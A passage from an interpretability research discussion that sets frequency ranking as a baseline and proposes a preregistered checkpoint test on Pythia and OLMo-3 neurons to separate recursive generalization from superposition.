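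The baseline is to rank the groups by how often they occur. Networks tend to learn common patterns first, and every text containing "diy" also contains "iy", so this ranking might give the right order without any theory of neurons. Recursive generalization would have to predict the order better than frequency does, especially where a rare pattern is supposed to have come first.

Recursive generalization and superposition also predict different things about which phrases a neuron will start responding to next. If networks pack unrelated features together because they seldom occur at the same time, a neuron for "diy" is no more likely to start responding to "do it yourself" than to an equally common phrase about volcanoes. If neurons generalize, they should pick up the related phrase far more often. To test this, a researcher could take a half-trained checkpoint, choose 100 neurons, and list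 for each one two equally common phrases that don't yet activate it, one related and one unrelated. If the neurons came to respond to both kinds equally often in later checkpoints, recursive generalization would have failed. The later checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-3 already exist, but the test would still be fair if the researcher finished the list before running them.
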